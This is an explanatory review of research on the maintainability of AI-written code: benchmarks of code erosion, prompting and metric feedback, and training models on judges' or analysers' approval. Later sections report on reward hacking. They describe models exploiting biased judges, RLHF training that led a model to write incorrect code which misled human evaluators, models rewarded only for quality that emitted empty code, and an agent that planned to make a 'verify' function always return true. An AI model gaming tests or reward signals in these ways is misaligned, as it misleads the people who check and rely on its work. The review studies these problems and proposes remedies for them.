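CodeHealth is a static metric that lowers a file's score for each code smell it contains. It is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Time is the most direct measure of maintainability in the table, but the 37-minute difference wasn't statistically significant. The interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower.

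That does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Times also varied for reasons unrelated to the inherited code. Some participants had to learn the Java tools, some struggled to set up the project, and they differed widely on when the work was good enough. Nearly half of the participants across the two phases took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

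The second phase began with 225 people, but the results cover only the third who submitted a working solution. If some people gave up because the code they inherited was bad, the reported times don't reflect their difficulties.

A second analysis, which accounted for the first programmer's skill and experience with AI, found a small gain in CodeHealth of 0.10 points (interval 0.02 to 0.19) when that person habitually used AI assistants. But CodeHealth measures the code's text and can miss maintenance problems. One participant reorganised part of the inherited code but left the rest in the old style, and commented, "This will undoubtedly create problems for whoever comes next". The finished code scored 8.66, above the average for either group.

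Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024. Most participants with AI used code completion or chat, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. People stayed closely involved in writing the code, which may be one reason the next programmer saw little difference. A reviewer who knows that somebody used such an assistant therefore learns little about how hard the code will be to extend. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of code that agents now write mostly by themselves.

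### Ratings and later effort on the same code

The research on the four web systems at Simula comes closest to combining opinions of code with data on how hard it was to change. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) notes that the experts assessed the systems before they went into use, so their opinions were forecasts. In *Code Smells As System-Level Indicators of Maintainability* (2013), Yamashita and Counsell compared those assessments with code smells and object-oriented metrics. Developers maintained the systems for up to four weeks, and the study recorded their hours and defects, which the comparison based on interviews had left out.

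Four systems are too few to show how reliable such experts are in general, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right. The systems also differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether good names and comments or something less visible influenced the experts.

CodeThread could be used for a larger test. Patel and colleagues have published their code and data, which include 454 cases where a later task succeeded on only one of two versions. Researchers could show both versions to maintainers and model judges, without saying who wrote them or what the later task was, and count how often they preferred the version on which the task succeeded.

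## Code that passes style checks and gets worse as it is extended

Pan and colleagues followed agents through three changes to existing projects. SlopCodeBench follows them through up to eight stages and starts from an empty folder, so each agent has to build on its own design decisions. The programs usually became more tangled and repetitive as they grew, while the density of small style faults barely rose. Telling agents to write clean code made the programs tidier from the start, but usually didn't stop the decline. It is less clear how much the decline matters, because the benchmark's measures of it do little to predict whether the agent's next change will work.

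### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the program it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. The specification covers only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

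The researchers also computed two static metrics. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, *CC*, and its number of lines of code:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } CC > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

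Suppose the shop's program has a `checkout` function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × √36 = 72. Two smaller functions each have a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, for a mass of 12 each. Erosion is 72 / 96, or 75%. If an agent adds gift vouchers inside `checkout`, bringing it to a complexity of 16 and 49 lines, its mass becomes 112 and erosion rises to 82%. If the agent instead puts the vouchers in a new function with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 62%. If it splits the original `checkout` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, even though the program contains the same decision points.

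Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or flagged by one of 137 rules for wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 50 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 / 200, or 35%. One rule listed on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page flags `a < b and b < c` because it can be shortened to `a < b < c` in Python.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication grew by 96%, but the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%. A checker that looked only for rule violations would therefore have reported almost no change.

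Opus 4.7's work on a resource-management tool called forge shows how this happens. Its `main` function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used Python's standard library to read the user's options. Seven checkpoints later it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and read the options with a handwritten loop along these lines:

```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[n + 1]
    n += 2
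elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[7:]
    n += 1
# ...and the same two branches for six other options
```

Someone reading one pair of branches in a diff would see nothing odd. But if the developers later decide to reject empty values, they will have to edit 14 branches.

### The comparison with 473 human projects

To see whether this is normal for growing software, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

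| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in level is large, and only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code, but they compare growth per checkpoint with growth per sampled commit. A checkpoint always adds features, while a commit might correct one line, and two sampled commits might be months apart. I put more weight on the share of projects that got worse, and by that measure the gap in verbosity is fairly small.

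The verbosity rules also favour people somewhat, because the researchers based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the programmers made a mistake. The machine-learning library transformers scores 0.45, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Programmers have to repeat some fixes, but they can change one family without risking the others. Erosion was slightly higher in the most popular projects (0.37) than in hobby projects (0.33), so it evidently doesn't prevent a project from succeeding.

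### Asking for cleaner code

The agents' basic instructions were only to solve the specification, which may explain why they neglected the design. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt asked for clean code and listed things to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt asked the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. The agents received these instructions again at every checkpoint. The table gives averages over the whole run, in the order basic / anti-slop / plan-first.

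| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.31 / 0.40 | 11.2% / 11.2% / 8.2% | $0.66 / $0.73 / $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 10.7% / 9.2% / 9.7% | $0.72 / $0.90 / $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.21 / 0.25 | 14.8% / 9.2% / 8.2% | $1.51 / $1.68 / $1.61 |

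The researchers report the improvement in the first version as up to a third for both measures in the abstract, but as up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity in the main text. In their table of whole-run averages, the anti-slop prompt lowers erosion by 34 to 57% and verbosity by 27 to 34%, though these averages can't settle what happened at the first checkpoint. "Up to a third" is about right for verbosity and too low for erosion.

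The programs then deteriorated at about the same pace as before, by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints. So an agent that starts with a tidy program will probably still have a tidier one several features later, but its design isn't necessarily easy to extend.

Some of the improvement comes from overlap between the prompt and the metrics. An agent told to avoid huge functions will write code with less erosion almost by definition.

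The two prompts raised costs by 12% on average, and the share of checkpoints passed fell by 2.4 points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. The drop in correctness is the less certain result. GPT 5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with anti-slop instead of 29, but these are single runs, and one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail because the old tests still apply. On the tests of core features alone, anti-slop lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and plan-first did slightly better than the basic prompt.

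Instructions seem to have a more lasting effect in *Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small data-checking tool in 160 sessions, then had to improve its readability, maintainability and error handling. Without style instructions, the first version averaged 2,560 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the revision added 266. When told to write the minimum code that works, the model averaged 1,113 tokens and added 175. Bohr concludes that instructions keep restraining growth but examples of concise code don't. However, the instructed programs grew more in percentage terms, by 16% compared with 10%, which is closer to what Orlanski and colleagues found. Neither comparison is obviously right, because a given piece of error handling takes about the same number of tokens in a short program as in a long one.

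In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Codex and Claude Code refactored projects over several rounds of requests for better code. Most of the improvement in complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt came in the first round, and all five models reached the analyser's top maintainability rating. The agents kept editing in later rounds, adding code and coupling without a matching gain in quality.

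### Complexity scores after every edit

More specific feedback did stop erosion. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with four newer models. After each turn in which an agent changed code, some agents got a general reminder to keep functions simple and well tested. Others got the same reminder plus a list of the functions they had just changed whose complexity was above 6. These are the erosion scores at the final checkpoint:

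| Model | No message (approximate) | Reminder | Reminder and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The left-hand scores show that newer models still write heavily eroded code when they aren't asked to avoid it. The reminder alone improved the scores considerably, and it accounted for nearly all of Haiku's improvement. Perhaps the reminder helped this much because these agents saw it after every edit, whereas Orlanski and colleagues gave their instructions once per checkpoint.

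However, the near-zero scores make the code look better than it is, because an agent can get below the threshold by cutting a long function into pieces, as in the `checkout` example. When Chapados and colleagues put functions with only one caller back into that caller, only 8 to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the models. The pieces can still be useful. Total branching also fell by 14 to 21% in those models' programs, and in a manual check of 20 large reductions from two of the models, 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately.

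Whether such pieces count as an improvement depends on how the metric is defined. In *slop code bench*, the post announcing the benchmark's first release, every function with only one caller raised the verbosity score. The same helper function would therefore have raised a program's verbosity score under the original definition, even though it would lower the erosion score under the current one.

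Agents that received the list along with a report on untested lines passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than those that received only the reminder. That difference could be due to chance, although another analysis of the same runs found a small but significant loss. Either way, removing almost all the erosion didn't make the programs work better.

### Better style scores and a worse Maintainability Index

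*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' code with developers' code on two static metrics, which gave opposite results. In each of its 100 tasks, two agents start from an old version of a real Python project and try to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, the other edits the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

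On the tasks that the agents solved, code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers' code on Pylint, a checker that covers naming, line length and similar conventions. Code from all 20 scored worse than the developers' on the Maintainability Index, the combined measure of size and complexity that Van Deursen criticised. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents' code looks clean but has underlying complexity.

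That may be true, but the index can't establish it. Part of what it measures can be on the surface too, as results from Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, suggest. They ran several static analysers on 65,663 programs written by 73 models for contest problems. These are averages for two of the models, counting only correct programs:

| Model and problems | Lines of code | Comment lines | Complexity | Maintainability Index |
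|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 12.6 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 12.8 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 38.7 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 42.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 40.7 |

On easy problems the two models' programs are almost equal in length and complexity, yet their scores differ by 16 points. Gemini wrote nearly a line of comments for every line of code, which is the obvious difference between them. Huang and colleagues used Radon, a Python tool whose version of the index adds points for comments. If the index in SWE-CI does the same, developers could have won partly by commenting more. The scores also fall steeply as programs get longer, so splitting code into more files could raise a project's average.

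Chen and colleagues counted wins and losses, which could come from very small differences. They also note that agents changed fewer lines than developers did, and they interpret the developers' extra lines as investment in abstraction and modularity. But they had instructed the agents to make only necessary changes and not to over-develop. The developers had no such limit, and some of their changes over those months may have been unrelated to the tests.

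The tests in SWE-CI give more direct evidence of whether models can change code safely. Most models avoided breaking a previously passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. These results probably exaggerate the problem, because the agents weren't allowed to run the tests themselves.

### Classes that the models left out

Static metrics can also fail to detect that something is missing from the code. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared Java programs for Kalah, a board game in which each player moves seeds around six houses and a store. Postgraduates on a software maintainability course wrote 93 of them in 2021, before AI assistants were common, and 57 in 2024. Three models wrote about 90 programs each under the most detailed design instructions.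 All the programs passed the same 19 tests.

Programs by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer code smells per thousand lines than the students' programs, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro had more. The researchers then checked whether each program had a class for each of six concepts in the rules:

| Concept | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
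| Board | 82% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Game | 68% | 63% | 96% | 33% | 99% |
| Player | 86% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Pit (a house or store) | 63% | 32% | 24% | 12% | 1% |
| House | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Store | 70% | 51% | 19% | 12% | 0% |

The typical student program had classes for five of the concepts in 2021 and four in 2024. The typical program written by a model had classes for two or three. Nobody knows how many of the 2024 students used AI, so the drop between the two years may have causes other than AI.

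A program without a `Store` class might keep all the seeds in one list of 14 numbers, with positions 6 and 13 standing for the stores. To add a variant that gives each player two stores, a programmer would have to find every calculation that relies on those positions. The list may well be the easier version to change if the variant only reverses the direction of play. Zhang and colleagues call the models' designs oversimplified, and they may be right, but they didn't have anyone change the programs. The coffee-machine experiments are a reason for caution, since junior programmers did worse when the design spread the work over more classes.

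Adding design guidance to the prompt cut GPT-5.4's median smell density from 71 to 16 per thousand lines. But GPT-5.4 never wrote a `House` or `Store` class, even when the fullest guidance explicitly asked it to base its classes on concepts in the requirements. Somebody judging its programs by their smell count would have seen a large improvement and overlooked the missing classes.

### How well the scores predict the next change

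Orlanski and colleagues checked how well the metrics for one version of a program predicted the agent's results at the next checkpoint.

| Metric for the current version | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Rule violations per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
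| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next feature will work, and it explains only about 3% of the variation in the cost of adding that feature. The number of lines of code predicts both better. But longer programs may not cause the extra cost, because the programs are longest at the late checkpoints of the most demanding problems.

This agrees with the results from agents that inherited code. Patel and colleagues found that static metrics didn't predict which version of a project an agent would succeed on, and Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents used somewhat fewer tokens on cleaner code but didn't pass more often. A tidy first version is therefore a reason to expect somewhat tidier later versions, and perhaps changes that take slightly fewer tokens, but not a reason to expect those changes to work.

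These experiments measured the dollars and tokens that agents used, though. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, while a person may need an afternoon, and Politowski and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate with code that had very long methods. Erosion could matter much more to human maintainers than these correlations suggest. To find out, someone would have to give programmers the early and late versions of the agents' programs and time them adding the same feature to each.

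## What training on reviewers' and judges' approval does to code

Developers can train a model on a quality score, which teaches it to write code that scores well. The score may come from people's choices, a model judge or a static analyser. If the score gives too much credit for surface signals, training could produce code that looks better but is no easier to change, or even harder.

Experiments have shown that training can exaggerate a bias that researchers have built into a judge, and that training on a code-quality score can produce code that people prefer when they read it. But no experiment has shown that training with a biased judge produces code that is harder to change.

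### From approval to reward

The preferences used to train a reward model can cover more than correctness. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for code, presents human preferences as a way to capture qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability and idiomatic style.

A developer's preference may change when it is turned into training data. At Meta, Wong and colleagues start with a developer's thumbs up or down on a review comment. A language model grades the quality of that feedback and rewrites it as a one-sentence critique for training a model judge. If the developer gave no reason, the language model supplies one, so the judge may learn from reasons that no developer gave.

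In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer rates each answer, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, or a model judge that awards points from a rubric. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

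$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards in the group}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four versions of the shop's function score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the first has an advantage of about −1.2, the middle two have an advantage of zero, and the last has an advantage of about 1.2.

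Published methods for training models to write code mostly score the code by running tests, not by whether reviewers or model judges approve of it. Paul and colleagues report that developers have largely avoided reward models at this stage, and that existing ones have limited ability to assess anything but correctness. It is therefore unclear how much reviewers' or judges' approval of style has shaped the code that current models write.

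### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a judge pays 0.6 for each unit of maintainability, *M*, and 0.4 for each unit of polish, *P*. Producing them takes effort, which costs $2M^2 + 0.5P^2$. Maintainability costs more because the model has to anticipate later changes, while polish mostly takes familiar habits such as adding comments. Training pushes the model towards the highest value of

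$$0.6M + 0.4P - 2M^2 - 0.5P^2$$

The best amount of each quality is the point where a little more would add as much effort as score. For maintainability, 0.6 = 4*M*, so *M* = 0.15. For polish, *P* = 0.4. The judge gives maintainability more weight, but the model produces over twice as much polish, which accounts for 0.16 of the total score of 0.25.

But the payment for polish hasn't reduced maintainability. A judge that paid only for maintainability would also get *M* = 0.15. The payment does harm only if the two qualities compete, so that more of one makes the other more expensive. Adding 1.2*MP* to the cost represents this:

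| Effect of polish on the cost of maintainability | Maintainability | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Raises it (add 1.2*MP*) | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Lowers it (subtract 1.2*MP*) | 0.42 | 0.91 |

In the middle row, maintainability falls by about two-thirds and polish falls slightly. In the bottom row, maintainability reaches 0.42, whereas it would reach 0.23 with a judge that rewarded only maintainability.

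Real surface signals could fit any of these rows. Good names in `calc` would make the next change easier, so they fit the bottom row. The discount class in `order_total` fits the middle row if the next change is the rule about books, because the programmer has to rework the layer first. A comment that repeats the line below it probably fits the top row. So training on a judge known to overvalue polish won't necessarily make a model's code less maintainable, and the only way to find out is to measure maintainability separately from the judge's score.

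### Training on the tests that people tend to write

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how rewarding a model for something close to evaluators' approval affects those evaluators. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a substitute.

In a pilot, people checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

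The researchers used this reward to train a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B on contest problems. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests.

| Evaluators' results | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

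Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless.

Incorrect programs written after training had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than those written before, so they didn't look cleaner. In one example, the original model put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and `if` statements with no helper functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on tests. The program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

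This result contradicts the simple prediction that training for approval produces code that looks readable. Wen and colleagues rewarded passing two easy tests and did not reward readability, so the model had no incentive to keep its code readable. A reward based on people's opinions of style could instead make code look more readable. People in the experiment also judged only whether programs were correct, and nobody tried to extend them, so it is better evidence about hidden faults than about maintainability.

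### Training against a judge with a known bias

When an ordinary judge's scores rise, it is hard to tell whether the answers are improving or the model is exploiting the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. In each training run, a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had one chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

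In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. On the health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Training with a bonus for particular words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. On the instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. Two runs showed no exploitation, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the model rarely produced the favoured feature.

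If the same happens with code, a bias towards good names or tidy structure might take hold early, because working code often has those features. The bias would also be harder to notice than self-praise. However, none of these runs involved code, and the researchers chose the size of the bonus. A real judge's preference for tidy code may be much weaker than that bonus.

A judge's preferences can also affect a system whose model gets no training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser made every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them, which raised the score without adding substance. The judge's approval was a weak guide even before this optimisation, since it had matched human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories,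 compared with 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it.

### Training on code-quality scores

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) provides the best evidence that training on a quality score can help. Its static analyser checks for problems such as excessive complexity, unused functions, missing documentation and unsafe handling of data. It weights each problem by severity, from 0.5 for a note to 10 for a critical fault, and adds the weights to get *W*. The quality score is 1/(1 + *W*), so a program with no problems scores 1 and a program with one low-severity problem (weight 1) scores 0.5.

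The full reward is weighted 0.5 for this score, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.2 for correct formatting. The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems. The table compares each baseline with the version trained on the quality reward.

| Model | Quality score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 / 0.88 | 57% / 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 / 0.89 | 60% / 61% |
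| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 / 0.86 | 31% / 22% |

People compared the Qwen model's programs with those of a version trained without the quality score, to check that the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy the analyser. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the program from the model trained with the quality score in 78.6% of 159 pairs. Its programs were also shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the preference.

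This shows that training on a static score can also raise human approval, but not that it makes the code easier to change. In one published pair of programs, the one from the quality-trained model had no unused import, labelled the types of its input and output, and returned early if the list was empty. These features might help a later programmer, but a reviewer can also see them in one reading, and nobody modified either program to test whether they do help.

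OLMo passed nearly nine percentage points fewer tests, although Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness didn't suffer. Their formula permits such a loss. A correctly formatted program with no quality problems earns 0.7 even if it fails every test, more than the 0.67 earned by a program that passes every test but has two low-severity problems.

Rewarding quality alone can have much worse results. Kadam describes REAL, a training method whose developers found that a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. An empty program scores well because it has no complex functions and breaks few style rules. In another study Kadam reviews, effectively empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index.

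#### When the same tool trains the model and marks the result

Many published gains are hard to interpret because the researchers trained a model on a tool's score and then used the same tool to measure the improvement. REAL measured its results with the detectors that had supplied its reward. CodeUltraFeedback used GPT-3.5 as a judge both to label the training data and to assess the results. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any aspect of code quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

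Kadam also ran new experiments with measures that training hadn't used. He trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways, all based on tests and static analysers. The first taught them to imitate solutions that passed the tests with no analyser findings. The second used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Here the preferred answer was the passing solution with fewer findings. The third used GRPO to reward programs that passed and had no findings.

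The comparison was demanding because the untrained models also got four attempts at each problem, and an analyser-based ranking picked the best one. Each cell lists the larger model's result first. The judge, which was not used in training, scored the code from 1 to 5.

| Method, all with best of four attempts | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
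| No training | 19.2 / 20.7 | 8.9 / 9.9 | 4.48 / 4.27 |
| Imitation | 16.7 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 4.54 / 4.37 |
| Preference pairs | 15.1 / 16.7 | 8.7 / 9.7 | 4.51 / 4.19 |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 14.0 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 4.51 / 4.44 |

Training with GRPO produced code in which the analyser found about a third fewer issues, but the other measures barely changed. People rated the trained models' code at most 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with an uncertainty of about 0.26.

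The table doesn't show that training made code worse, either. Polish rose, while maintainability, as far as complexity scores and ratings can measure it, stayed about the same. The result doesn't contradict Robeyns and Aitchison, who trained a much smaller model and didn't compare it with a selection from four attempts. For Kadam's larger model, selection alone raised the judge's score from 3.74 to 4.48.

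Preferences can also favour design patterns directly. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) put five examples in models' prompts, each pairing a model's class diagram with a preferred one by experts. The models' new diagrams then followed more of the expected design principles. The researchers also scored diagrams by whether they contained Observer or Strategy (a pattern that puts interchangeable rules in separate classes), as experts' reference designs did. No training took place, but if such preferences were used as a reward, a design would earn credit for containing Observer even if the system never needed a second display.

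### Whether a style bonus cancels out within a task

A judge's preference for certain styles arguably matters less in training than on a leaderboard, because training often compares answers to the same task. If the model always writes in a style that earns an extra 0.2 from the judge, the group's average also rises by 0.2, and no answer's advantage over that average changes. A shared bonus also cancels out in preference pairs where both answers solve the same problem, as they do for the code reward model *CodeScaler* (2026), because training uses only the difference between their scores. Faros AI's audit fits this argument, since it found no style effect beyond chance when its judge picked the best of several patches for one task.

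The argument holds for a constant bonus, but answers to one task can differ in style. In *PreMaQ*, Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt 2,695 Python tasks. On tasks that at least two models solved, the best and worst correct programs differed by an average of 2.83 points out of 10 on a code-smell score based on a style checker, and by 8.49 points out of 100 on the Maintainability Index. These are differences between models, and answers from a single model may be more alike.

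GRPO can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose four versions of the shop's function all pass the tests and the judge considers them equally maintainable. Three score 0.80, and the fourth scores 0.82 for its neater comments. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so the fourth version gets an advantage of 1.5. It would get the same advantage if the bonus were 0.20. A slight preference can therefore decide which answer training reinforces when the answers are otherwise equal, but it would have little effect if they differed greatly in correctness.

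How often the model produces the favoured feature matters too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges of maths answers that sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied the number of answers in a training step by how often the model produced such a pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. With 256 answers in a step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge three times in four would earn

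$$256 \times 0.01 \times 0.75 = 1.92$$

rewards per step. That happens to be the lowest value at which any pattern took off in their main experiment. In all 12 of the main runs where the model began exploiting the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest value by this calculation. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six.

The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data because it almost never produced them by itself. Even then, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An answer that earns the only reward in its group of eight has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.35 for each rewarded answer when seven of the eight earn a reward.

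Comments and helper functions differ from a lone brace because models already produce them all the time. A style bonus affects training only if some answers in a group have more of the favoured feature than others. Once every answer has a comment at the top, a judge that only checks for one gives them all the same bonus, which no longer affects training. A judge that prefers longer comments could keep pushing the model to lengthen them. This extends Lyu and colleagues' reasoning from maths to code, where nobody has tested it.

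### The link that nobody has tested

None of these experiments tests every step from training on approval to how easily the code can be changed later. Wang and colleagues used a biased judge and a measure independent of its bias, but they didn't study code. Robeyns and Aitchison trained on code quality and asked people what they preferred, but nobody later changed the code. The experiments that gave agents later tasks on existing code didn't vary the training of the agents that wrote it.

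Code that looks clean but is complex underneath could have another cause. Chen and colleagues, who reported this pattern in SWE-CI, suggest that models learn explicit, local conventions more easily than the implicit qualities of a whole codebase. If so, a model never trained on anyone's approval could show the same pattern.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same problems. One copy would get a judge's ordinary score, and the other would get that score plus a known bonus for one kind of polish, such as extra layers of abstraction. New agents and programmers would then make the same changes to both models' code, using only programs that had passed the same tests. If the second model's code won more approval but more of the changes to it failed, that would show that rewarding this kind of polish produces code that is better liked but harder to change, at least with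 that judge.

### Remedies

The most established remedy is to run the code. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass the full tests instead of the two simplest ones. Its programs became more correct, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Tests work better as a condition for getting any score than as one part of a total. A program that fails then gets no credit for quality, much as a failed blocker sets a FrontierCode score to zero. The spotless program that failed every test would score 0 instead of 0.7.

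A gate is only as reliable as its tests, and models can learn to cheat them. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a `verify` function always return true. A gate also can't separate two designs that both work. `calc` and `order_total` both pass the shop's tests, so which one training reinforces depends entirely on the quality score, including any style bias in it.

Scope limits would discourage a model from winning approval with unneeded functions or unrelated edits. They might also counter a preference for length. Kadam reports that this preference is a major influence in training on human feedback for ordinary text, but no study in the review measured its effect on code quality. But rewards based only on static analysers already push models towards very short programs, and a strict limit would add to that pressure. It could also favour copying ten lines over moving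 them into a shared function. None of the training experiments described here tested a scope limit, so its effect on later changes is unknown.

Developers can also check a judge before they train on it. Lyu and colleagues' calculation suggests measuring how much the judge over-rewards a feature it favours and how often that feature appears in a sample of the model's answers. During training, developers can track a second measure outside the reward to see when the two diverge. This measure should differ in kind from the reward, since scores from two analysers that count similar problems would probably rise together.

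The most direct remedy is to reward the success of later changes. After the model writes several versions of a program, other agents would attempt the same hidden changes on each version, and the reward would depend on how many they completed without breaking earlier tests. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain already use similar designs to evaluate code. Kadam's classification of 628 studies lists ten sources of feedback, from compilers to reward models. Success at a later change isn't one of them, though a study that used it could fall under running tests.

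This kind of check can find problems that a metric misses. In MaintainCoder, another study that Kadam reviews, multi-agent systems scored well on the Maintainability Index, but their code became less correct after the requirements changed.

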